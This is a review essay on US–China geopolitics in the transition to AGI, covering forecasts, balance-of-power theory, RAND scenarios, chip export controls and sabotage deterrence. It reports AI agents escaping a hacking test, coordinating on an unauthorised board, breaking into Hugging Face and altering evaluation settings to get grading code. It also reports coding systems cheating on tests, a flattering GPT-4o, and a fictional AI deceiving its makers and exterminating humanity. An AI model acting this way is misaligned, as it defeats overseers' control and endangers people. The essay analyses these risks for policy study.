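# Balance of power, competition or cooperation: geopolitical stability in the transition to AGI

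## What a stable transition to AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks of economic or military value. The transition to AGI is the period in which such systems arrive and spread through economies and armed forces. International relations scholars study it because technology has long shaped the balance of power between states, and systems that do the work of scientists, engineers and staff officers could shift that balance further and faster than earlier inventions did. The United States and China lead AI development, and both have nuclear weapons. Most of the literature therefore concerns how they will treat each other during the transition.

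Two rival powers could go through the transition to AGI in open competition, in a balance of power that deters either from trying to dominate, or under agreements that limit what each may build. Comparing these paths requires defining some terms first.

### Definitions and forecasts

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, also from RAND, describe systems that match or exceed people in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains. Their definition is less demanding, since an AI could meet it without being able to compose a good symphony. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind,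 distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

The definition of AGI affects policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Their advice also depended on whether they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the second (a first-mover advantage). Those who did wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

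Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind, so American officials who use the phrase may be referring to less capable systems, such as chatbots.) The route from AGI to ASI that worries people most is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI helps engineer a better AI, which then helps more with the next one. The same feedback can run through chip design and production, and each improvement also attracts more investment. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

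A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A first-mover advantage can be large and still fall well short of that. Britain's early start in the industrial revolution let it project power around the globe for two centuries, but never let it dictate to every other country. Much of the alarm about AGI comes from assuming that AGI leads to an intelligence explosion, that the explosion leads to superintelligence, and that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For instance, two countries might have their explosions months apart, or a superintelligence might be unable to disarm a fleet of nuclear submarines.

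*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave one of the shortest forecasts for the first step. The forecasters belong to a group called the AI Futures Project, and all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They mean, roughly, an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and sack all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. Their most bullish previous forecast, from Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

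Lifland and colleagues changed their view mainly because of one estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on an uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But they also tried several cruder extrapolations, most of which pointed to late 2027 or mid-2028.

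Other forecasts from inside the industry are close to this. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI three to six years later. He would consider minimal AGI reached once a system had passed tests of all typical human cognitive tasks and teams with full access to its workings had searched for months without finding a weak point. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Hassabis, also a DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years.

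In an older survey, from 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a very different forecast, with even odds of machines outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. One reason to trust the survey less is that Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. These findings don't settle the date, but they do mean that an arrangement between states that takes ten years to negotiate may come too late to matter.

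### What "stability" can mean

People who call for a stable transition to AGI may want different things. Some want to avoid war between great powers. Others want to prevent any single actor from becoming able to dictate to the rest. Still others want to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer be corrected.

Rendall and colleagues make nearly the same division when they list the dangers of a race: a rival overtakes you, the race triggers a war, or humanity loses control of what it has built. The difference is that they define the first danger from one country's point of view. An American monopoly on superintelligence would end the United States' fear of being overtaken but confirm China's. Domination by one actor is a danger whoever the actor is.

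In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States compete hard to build a healthy lead in AI, use part of that lead to make its AI safe, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. If the plan worked, it would prevent war, because nobody could fight the leader, and loss of control, because the leader would have taken the time to get safety right. It would still fail the remaining test, because one government would decide what every other government may do. Rendall and colleagues add that such a monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States.

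Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a nuclear war or from AI escaping everyone's control, but they are direct opponents on domination, because each would rather hold a decisive advantage than face one. This difference is one reason Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail.

### Does equal power keep the peace?

International relations has an old quarrel about whether equality between great powers is safe, and the debate over AGI has inherited it.

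The disagreement starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond in kind, even if none of them wants war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive preparations from its offensive ones. With AI, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software vulnerabilities for engineers to patch can also find them for attackers, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite whatever is running inside it. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles can be counted, whereas estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong.

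Nobody knows the answer to Jervis's first question yet. Some analysts fear that AI will help attackers design biological weapons or locate submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those directed by a superintelligence.

Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each has to look after itself. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others arm themselves or ally against it, which tends to restore the balance. Waltz thought a world with two great powers was especially stable, because each can watch the other and neither depends much on its allies.

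A.F.K. Organski argued nearly the reverse in *World Politics* (1958). In his power transition theory, international order is a hierarchy with one dominant state at the top. Peace holds while that state is far ahead, because a challenger would lose and the leader has no need to fight. The danger comes when a rising state that dislikes the existing order approaches parity with the leader.

So if China caught up with the United States in AI, a follower of Waltz would be reassured, while a follower of Organski would worry. Both can be partly right, because Waltz was mostly concerned with how power is distributed and Organski with what happens as it shifts. Two states that reach parity slowly and stay there are in a different position from two that pass through it in eight months, and an intelligence explosion would shift power about as fast as anyone has imagined.

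The leader could also pull further ahead while the challenger watches the gap become permanent, a case Organski did not have in mind. That gives the challenger a motive for preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to answer an imminent threat. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought such wars before when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but they also see reasons, including nuclear weapons, to doubt that this would happen here.

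Neither theory has much to offer on loss of control, because both rest on the assumption that states will be the most powerful actors in the world. Rendall and colleagues drop that assumption and suggest that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself take the top place in the hierarchy.

### Competition, balance and cooperation

Under unchecked competition, states build AI as fast as they can, with no working deterrent or binding agreement to restrain them. A balance of power is a distribution of capabilities or threats under which no state can dominate the rest or expects to succeed by trying. In a cooperative framework, states agree to limits, shared rules or joint development. Such frameworks can range from a hotline for incidents to a treaty with inspections.

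Unchecked competition, a balance of power and a cooperative framework differ in what would stop a government from making a bid for dominance. Under unchecked competition, only its own budget and caution would stop it. In a balance of power, the government judges that its rivals would make the bid fail or do it more harm than good. In a meaningful cooperative framework, it has also made a commitment, and other states have some way to check whether it is keeping it.

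Real arrangements will be mixtures. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance, is on its own a balance of power. If the United States and China signed a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, and each kept the ability to sabotage any data centre that broke the cap, the result would be a cooperative framework enforced by deterrence, because the limit would come from an agreement. Each side would also know what would provoke the other, instead of having to guess.

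Limited cooperation is compatible with a balance of power. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while continuing to aim missiles at each other. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar mixture, in which a global security architecture keeps enough stability among actors who continue to compete. Cooperation among allies, however, can be directed against a rival. If democracies pool their chips and talent to keep China behind, they are cooperating with each other, but China would see this as competition.

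War, domination and loss of control are outcomes that a path can lead to, not additional paths. If a scenario is described only by its outcome, readers may not see how the world got there.

### How published scenarios divide the future

RAND's set of scenarios is a good example. Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and settled on eight. They chose scenarios for the size of their impact and did not try to pick the most likely ones. The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is (several actors racing closely or one in front) and in who gains power (the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts). Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that these two axes affect each other. If training becomes cheap, for example, more actors can build AGI and any one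 country would find it harder to dominate. The last column below shows which of the three paths each scenario is closest to.

| RAND scenario | Development | Who gains power | Nearest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | United States | Unchecked competition, with cooperation among allies |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries | Balance of power, a precarious one |
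| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Neither side | Unchecked competition, with non-state actors joining in |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Nobody: development halts | Cooperative framework, weakly verified |
| The New '90s | One leader | United States | Unchecked competition, ending in US dominance |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One leader | China | Unchecked competition, ending in Chinese advantage |
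| The AGI Coup | One leader | Neither side | Unchecked competition, ending in loss of control |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One leader | Nobody: development halts | Unchecked competition, ending in war |

"The New '90s" is named after the decade in which the United States had no serious rival. American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. The technology is better at finding security holes than at closing them, which favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control and does not let it spread. Other countries reach AGI more than a year later and put it to use years later, perhaps because export controls deny them enough compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. The United States then decides who gets access. Pavel and colleagues have to assume a lot to reach this outcome, including that the AI does what its makers intend and that adversaries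 are too weak to push back.

In "Cold War 2" the United States and China end up with roughly equivalent AGI, although each has tried to deny the other the means to build it. Development stays expensive, which keeps most others out, and the two compete to lock third countries into their own systems. RAND classes this as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its clear lead. Neither side can dominate, so in Waltz's terms this is a balance, but it is a tense one. Taiwan and the South China Sea are still in dispute, autonomous ships and aircraft add ways for an incident to start, and the rivalry leaves little room to work together on safety. Parity does not slow development, and both governments keep building as fast as they can. The scenario therefore avoids domination but leaves the other two dangers in place.

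"The Corked Bottle" begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both sign but continue development in secret, more slowly than before, so RAND's label of "halted" overstates the treaty's effect. Verification of compliance is patchy, and each side has to watch for hints of cheating, such as a suspicious run of scientific breakthroughs or an unexplained jump in growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated. The treaty does keep AGI away from non-state actors.

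Six of the eight scenarios fall under unchecked competition, and each of the six ends differently, so not much about the outcome can be predicted from competition alone. Because of how Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios, the count is little evidence of which path is likely. None of the eight includes a working treaty between rivals. One of the sketches RAND showed its interviewees, "New Renaissance", described a world in which AGI development continues under strict controls and science flourishes, but none of the final eight is quite like it.

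*The future of AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, also sorts futures by centralisation, but its second question is how fast AI advances rather than who gains. Either automated research drives AI quickly towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or progress levels off into narrower tools. From this it builds five scenarios, each with two endings. In the slow scenario, "Plateau", good training data runs out, investors lose interest, and progress has flattened by late 2026. Talk of an arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect a decisive military edge. Plateau belongs to none of the three paths, since AGI does not arrive. It is also out of date, as Todd found in October 2026 that the main drivers of AI progress were all still working.

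Their "Big AI" scenario starts from competition between companies, with China held back by a shortage of hardware. A few American firms consolidate control of the market, and in one of the two endings they become too powerful for even governments to challenge. A small group then dominates without any state having won, an outcome that RAND's question about whether the United States or its adversaries gain does not capture. The set also covers geopolitical competition, which belongs with unchecked competition, and a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI. A take-off is harder to place because the term describes the speed of AI development, not how states behave towards each other. It could begin during a race, in a standoff between equals, or in a laboratory operating in breach of a treaty that required its closure.

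## Competition: the case for staying ahead and the case against

Most people who want the United States to compete hard over AI accept that doing so is dangerous but think holding back would be worse. Competition can mean either keeping a general technological advantage over China, which American governments have tried to do for years, or racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count a state as racing if the wish to get AGI first drives most of its decisions about advanced AI. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

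American leaders often talk as if they were racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. More recently, as Rendall and colleagues record, President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The case for a lead

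Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it. It needs four assumptions that, if all true, make holding back look reckless: AGI is feasible soon; a state gains a decisive strategic advantage if it controls AGI and its competitors do not; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other state is racing or soon will.

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the case for staying ahead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he proposed using part of an American lead to work on safety. If a developer finds signs of deception in its newest system, a two-year lead lets it stop for six months to investigate and still be in front, whereas with a two-month lead it would have to choose between investigating and staying ahead. Because this argument concerns loss of control, it should appeal even to people who don't much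 mind who wins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that slowing everyone down might not help, because it could also slow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. That research may depend on having advanced systems, since results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves.

However, a lead only gives its holder the option of slowing down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would slow down, because the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about alignment. The American lead is also shared by several competing companies. A company that is a year ahead of China but three weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor cannot slow down for a year without that competitor overtaking it.

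Another argument is that democracies should set the terms on which AI enters the world. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with any country that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining opponents would do better by joining than by competing.

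In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that China's access to chips would determine whether both China and the United States had very capable AI or, at least for a while, only the United States and its allies did. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) put more weight on safety, arguing that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Amodei also wanted to bar democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home.

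Supporters of competition also expect rivals to cheat on any pact. Aschenbrenner thought an agreement would be especially fragile around the time of an intelligence explosion. When two countries have thousands of nuclear warheads each, a few hidden ones change little, but a few months of secret AI research might be decisive. Countries have cheated on a large scale before, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention.

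A world with one clear leader may be more stable than one with two equals, as Organski's theory implies. A challenger that is far behind may accept terms it would refuse from an equal, and the leader can pause without falling behind, which neither side can do in a close race. But the challenger may attack while the gap is still growing.

### Would moving faster be safer?

Aschenbrenner wanted speed so that the United States would win, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks speed could reduce the risk of war whoever is ahead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the problem. Kreps's and Brundage's papers both appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

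Kreps starts from the security dilemma. States get into crises because they misread each other's capabilities and intentions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The most dangerous time is therefore the period before AGI, when everyone suspects something powerful is coming but nobody knows how close their rivals are. Shortening that period would leave less time for mistakes.

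Kreps also expects AGI to help once it arrives, more as a forecasting tool than as a weapon. A government could use it to estimate how its sanctions would hurt its own economy, or whether a blockade would escalate. Governments and companies would each build their own systems but agree on common methods for testing them. Rivals whose forecasts roughly matched would be less likely to surprise each other.

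The argument depends on Kreps's explicit assumption that governments and leading companies can tell roughly how far the others have got from test results, the amount of compute in use and what developers disclose. She concedes that this transparency is hard to arrange, because a state that opens up may lose out if its rival stays secretive. She suggests proceeding in small steps that each side can check.

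Brundage argues that competition already makes developers careless. External testers once had months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and coding systems from several companies cheated on programming problems. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Leading companies were also years away from reliably keeping out the best state hackers.

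These failures did limited damage because the systems were not very capable. Brundage expects that to change, and forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He worries about biological and cyber attacks, loss of control, and a pre-emptive war by a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail. He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any leader understands it. The Cold War powers had years to work out hotlines and doctrines, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks.

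The collection's editors think the disagreement depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. It probably does, because a government that believes the first to AGI wins has a strong reason to hide how close it is. A faster race may therefore produce the uncertainty that Kreps wants to escape. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the ambiguous period very long. If the forecasters who now expect it around 2027 or 2028 are right, that period will be short whatever governments do, and speeding up would gain little.

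### Denying China chips

The United States tries to slow China mainly by controlling exports of AI chips. According to Brundage, American companies such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI chips together with a few foreign companies, namely TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Because so few companies are involved, Washington can make it hard for China to buy the chips. Chinese researchers can still have good ideas, but with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments, train only smaller models and operate fewer copies of them.

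The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run the US controls on AI chip exports since they began in 2022. For the next three years, the government presumed that it would deny any licence to sell a high-end AI chip to China, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), by the law firm Covington.

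BIS now considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The rule also caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia's best chips are still off limits. NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reported that the approval covered neither the Blackwell generation nor its successor, Rubin.

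Since then Washington has mostly been closing gaps. One was that Chinese companies might obtain chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence wherever its subsidiary is (Quartz, 2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains another gap: a Chinese company that could not buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre.

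In November 2026, the Commerce Department placed new limits on renting remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. The Megaspeed case concerns the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, and House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled the investigation.

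The controls have clearly made chips harder for China to get, but nobody can say precisely how much harder. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* found no clear data on China's total compute, which comes from a mix of Huawei chips, older Nvidia models and smuggled chips. Huawei's best available chip at the time had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which the United States had banned from sale to China since 2022, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment limited how many Huawei could produce.

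The H200 could ease the shortage considerably. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia used to sell in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap would allow the equivalent of 900,000 H200s, but actual sales may be much lower. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

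American policy now combines two theories of how to stay ahead. Amodei and others who favor denying China advanced chips believe that every one it gets shortens the American lead. The Commerce Department argues that controlled sales of the H200 strengthen the American technology industry. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software would also have less reason to switch to Huawei. Rendall and colleagues saw the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. The November rule, issued after their paper, suggests the opposite.

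Denial also works only for a limited time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that superpowers will build domestic supply chains within a few years. Brundage points out that a separate Chinese supply chain would make the world's compute harder to track and weaken the incentive to negotiate. So denial may give the United States more time now but make an agreement harder to reach later.

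### Where critics think a race would end

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* examines where unchecked competition would lead, assuming AI can automate the main bottlenecks in AI research. Once that happens, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing. Both superpowers' governments expect this and spend heavily to be first. If progress is predictable, or the leader cannot hide its work, the country behind eventually realises that waiting means total defeat.

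According to the paper, the race can end in three ways: the leader gains a decisive advantage over everyone, the trailing country attacks to prevent that, or someone loses control of an AI powerful enough to defeat any army. Middle powers can do little except ally with one superpower and hope that it wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a war. Even then, it could do as it liked with them. The argument is a chain of inferences, and much of it depends on the leader's advantage growing without limit. The paper itself says that the future becomes much harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate research.

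Rendall and colleagues describe the same three dangers and explain how a race would bring them about. A race has at most one winner, which may not be the United States. Racing could also lead to war by speeding up the automation of military decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might even automate its nuclear launches, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state could also enter a crisis confident of winning because it did not know that its rival had already hacked its systems.

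On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race takes time and researchers away from safety and makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work on the problem together. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, as warning that officials who see falling behind as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

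War games offer some support for the fear of war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by the researchers who run the game Intelligence Rising, reports that good safety work frequently came to nothing at the end of the game because states that were behind started a conflict to avoid a rival's hegemony. This is weak evidence about real governments, since players know that nobody will die. It does suggest that people in that position find an attack tempting.

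The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, tells a similar story in more detail. A fictional American company automates its research, China steals one of its models, and by late 2027 China is only a couple of months behind. Then the company's researchers find evidence that their newest AI has been deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings.

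In the "race" ending, the committee in charge keeps using the AI because it fears China. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to it. The successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, strikes a sham deal with its Chinese counterpart and, in 2030, uses biological weapons to wipe out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the suspect AI, brings in outside researchers and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. The United States stays ahead by pooling its companies' compute and eventually reaches a settlement with China. Humanity survives, although a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power.

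Both sides can cite this story in their favor. Supporters of competition can say that the American lead made the slowdown possible. But the committee has the same lead in both endings, and in one of them it refuses to use that lead to slow down.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's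 research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It supports that claim well, and also shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without permission and that one of the world's leading developers failed to contain them. Earlier warnings about loss of control relied heavily on theory and small laboratory experiments, whereas in this incident the agents broke into another company's systems.

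The incident fell short of a full loss of control, in which people can no longer correct the AI. OpenAI and METR could reconstruct what the agents had done and why. The agents' actions were aimed at a good score, and METR did not find that they were aimed at lasting power. Because the test was about hacking, the agents' hacking is less surprising than their escape from the test. The incident also does not prove that racing was to blame. A developer under no competitive pressure might have made the same mistakes, though it would have had more time to find them.

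### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of a race can accept all these dangers and still say that losing would be worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reply that the assumptions that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know what is at stake and care above all about survival.

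If so, each government should regard the other's project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. First, China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. Second, the United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would be visible in power consumption, construction and the movements of researchers. Third, China might refrain from war because it expected to win the race. That would require a close race, which would remove the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted the American lead to provide.

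Espionage makes the dilemma worse. The American lead shrinks if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. Open discussion of American aims doesn't help either, since anyone in Beijing can read the essay in which Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991".

Loss of control also becomes more dangerous under the racers' assumptions. An AI that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably have to advance extremely fast to give a decisive advantage over rivals who are also improving, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a race meant to defend democracy could make a coup easy.

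Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the racing view, states face a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are illustrative, and the two papers' arguments depend only on their order.

| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 3 each |
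| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a state needs little trust in its rival, and an agreement could work with quite imperfect verification. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is higher for every possible *p*, so a state gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

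The strength of this argument depends on whether governments see the payoffs this way. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will race. A government that wanted to dominate as well as survive would also value winning more than the trust dilemma assumes. The risk of war may also be lower than the argument suggests. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival, although they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change that.

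### If the lead is useful but not decisive

The trap applies to people who believe that superintelligence will be decisive. Many supporters of competition believe only that leading in AI will bring wealth and military strength, not that it will let anyone dictate to a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argues that AGI is unlikely to overcome that deterrence.

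If AI would not give any country a decisive advantage, much of the trap disappears. China would have less reason to risk a nuclear war over an American lead that it could survive and perhaps overcome. Losing control of an AI that could not defeat an army would be less catastrophic. But the case for racing also becomes much less urgent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no lead would be final, and that the losers could catch up or band together against the winner. The case for ordinary competition would remain. Katzke and Futerman do not claim to refute it, and they say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

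Ordinary competition can still do harm. Brundage found companies cutting corners on commercial products even though no decisive advantage was at stake. A useful lead could also make restraint harder to agree on. If racing alone brings moderate gains and little danger, the payoffs look more like the prisoner's dilemma, so governments would need strong verification and penalties to keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a narrower ban on superintelligence projects.

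The leader might also gain a decisive advantage slowly, by pulling further ahead each year. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely, because other countries would have time to copy the technology or interfere. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the gap will widen this way once AI automates research. If that is right, the country behind would again have a motive to attack, and it would have plenty of warning.

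What governments believe may matter more than what is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on their expectations of a technology, however mistaken. Suppose an American lead would be modest, but American officials keep promising dominance and Chinese officials believe them. The United States would then risk a preventive attack without ever gaining the dominance its officials had promised.

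## Balance of power through the threat of sabotage

The fear that a country falling behind might attack the leader could stop anyone from trying to dominate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

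### How MAIM is supposed to work

If a government learns that a rival is close to superintelligence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to disable the rival's project, because waiting is dangerous whether the rival keeps control of the system or loses it. If every great power expects its rivals to react this way, none gains by trying to reach superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend this reasoning against critics. They say promises of good behaviour would not help, because an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. It would not help much either that the leading countries are only months apart, because the country in front might start an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully automated AI research, and the resulting intelligence explosion could put it out of reach.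 They also think a developer is especially likely to lose control during a recursion, because AI systems would be designing their successors with hardly any oversight, so even the leader's allies would have reason to worry.

They think sabotage is feasible, too. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too big and too hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security, so a capable intelligence service can find out what they are doing. The supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A government could fix these weaknesses, but the time and effort would slow down its AI development.

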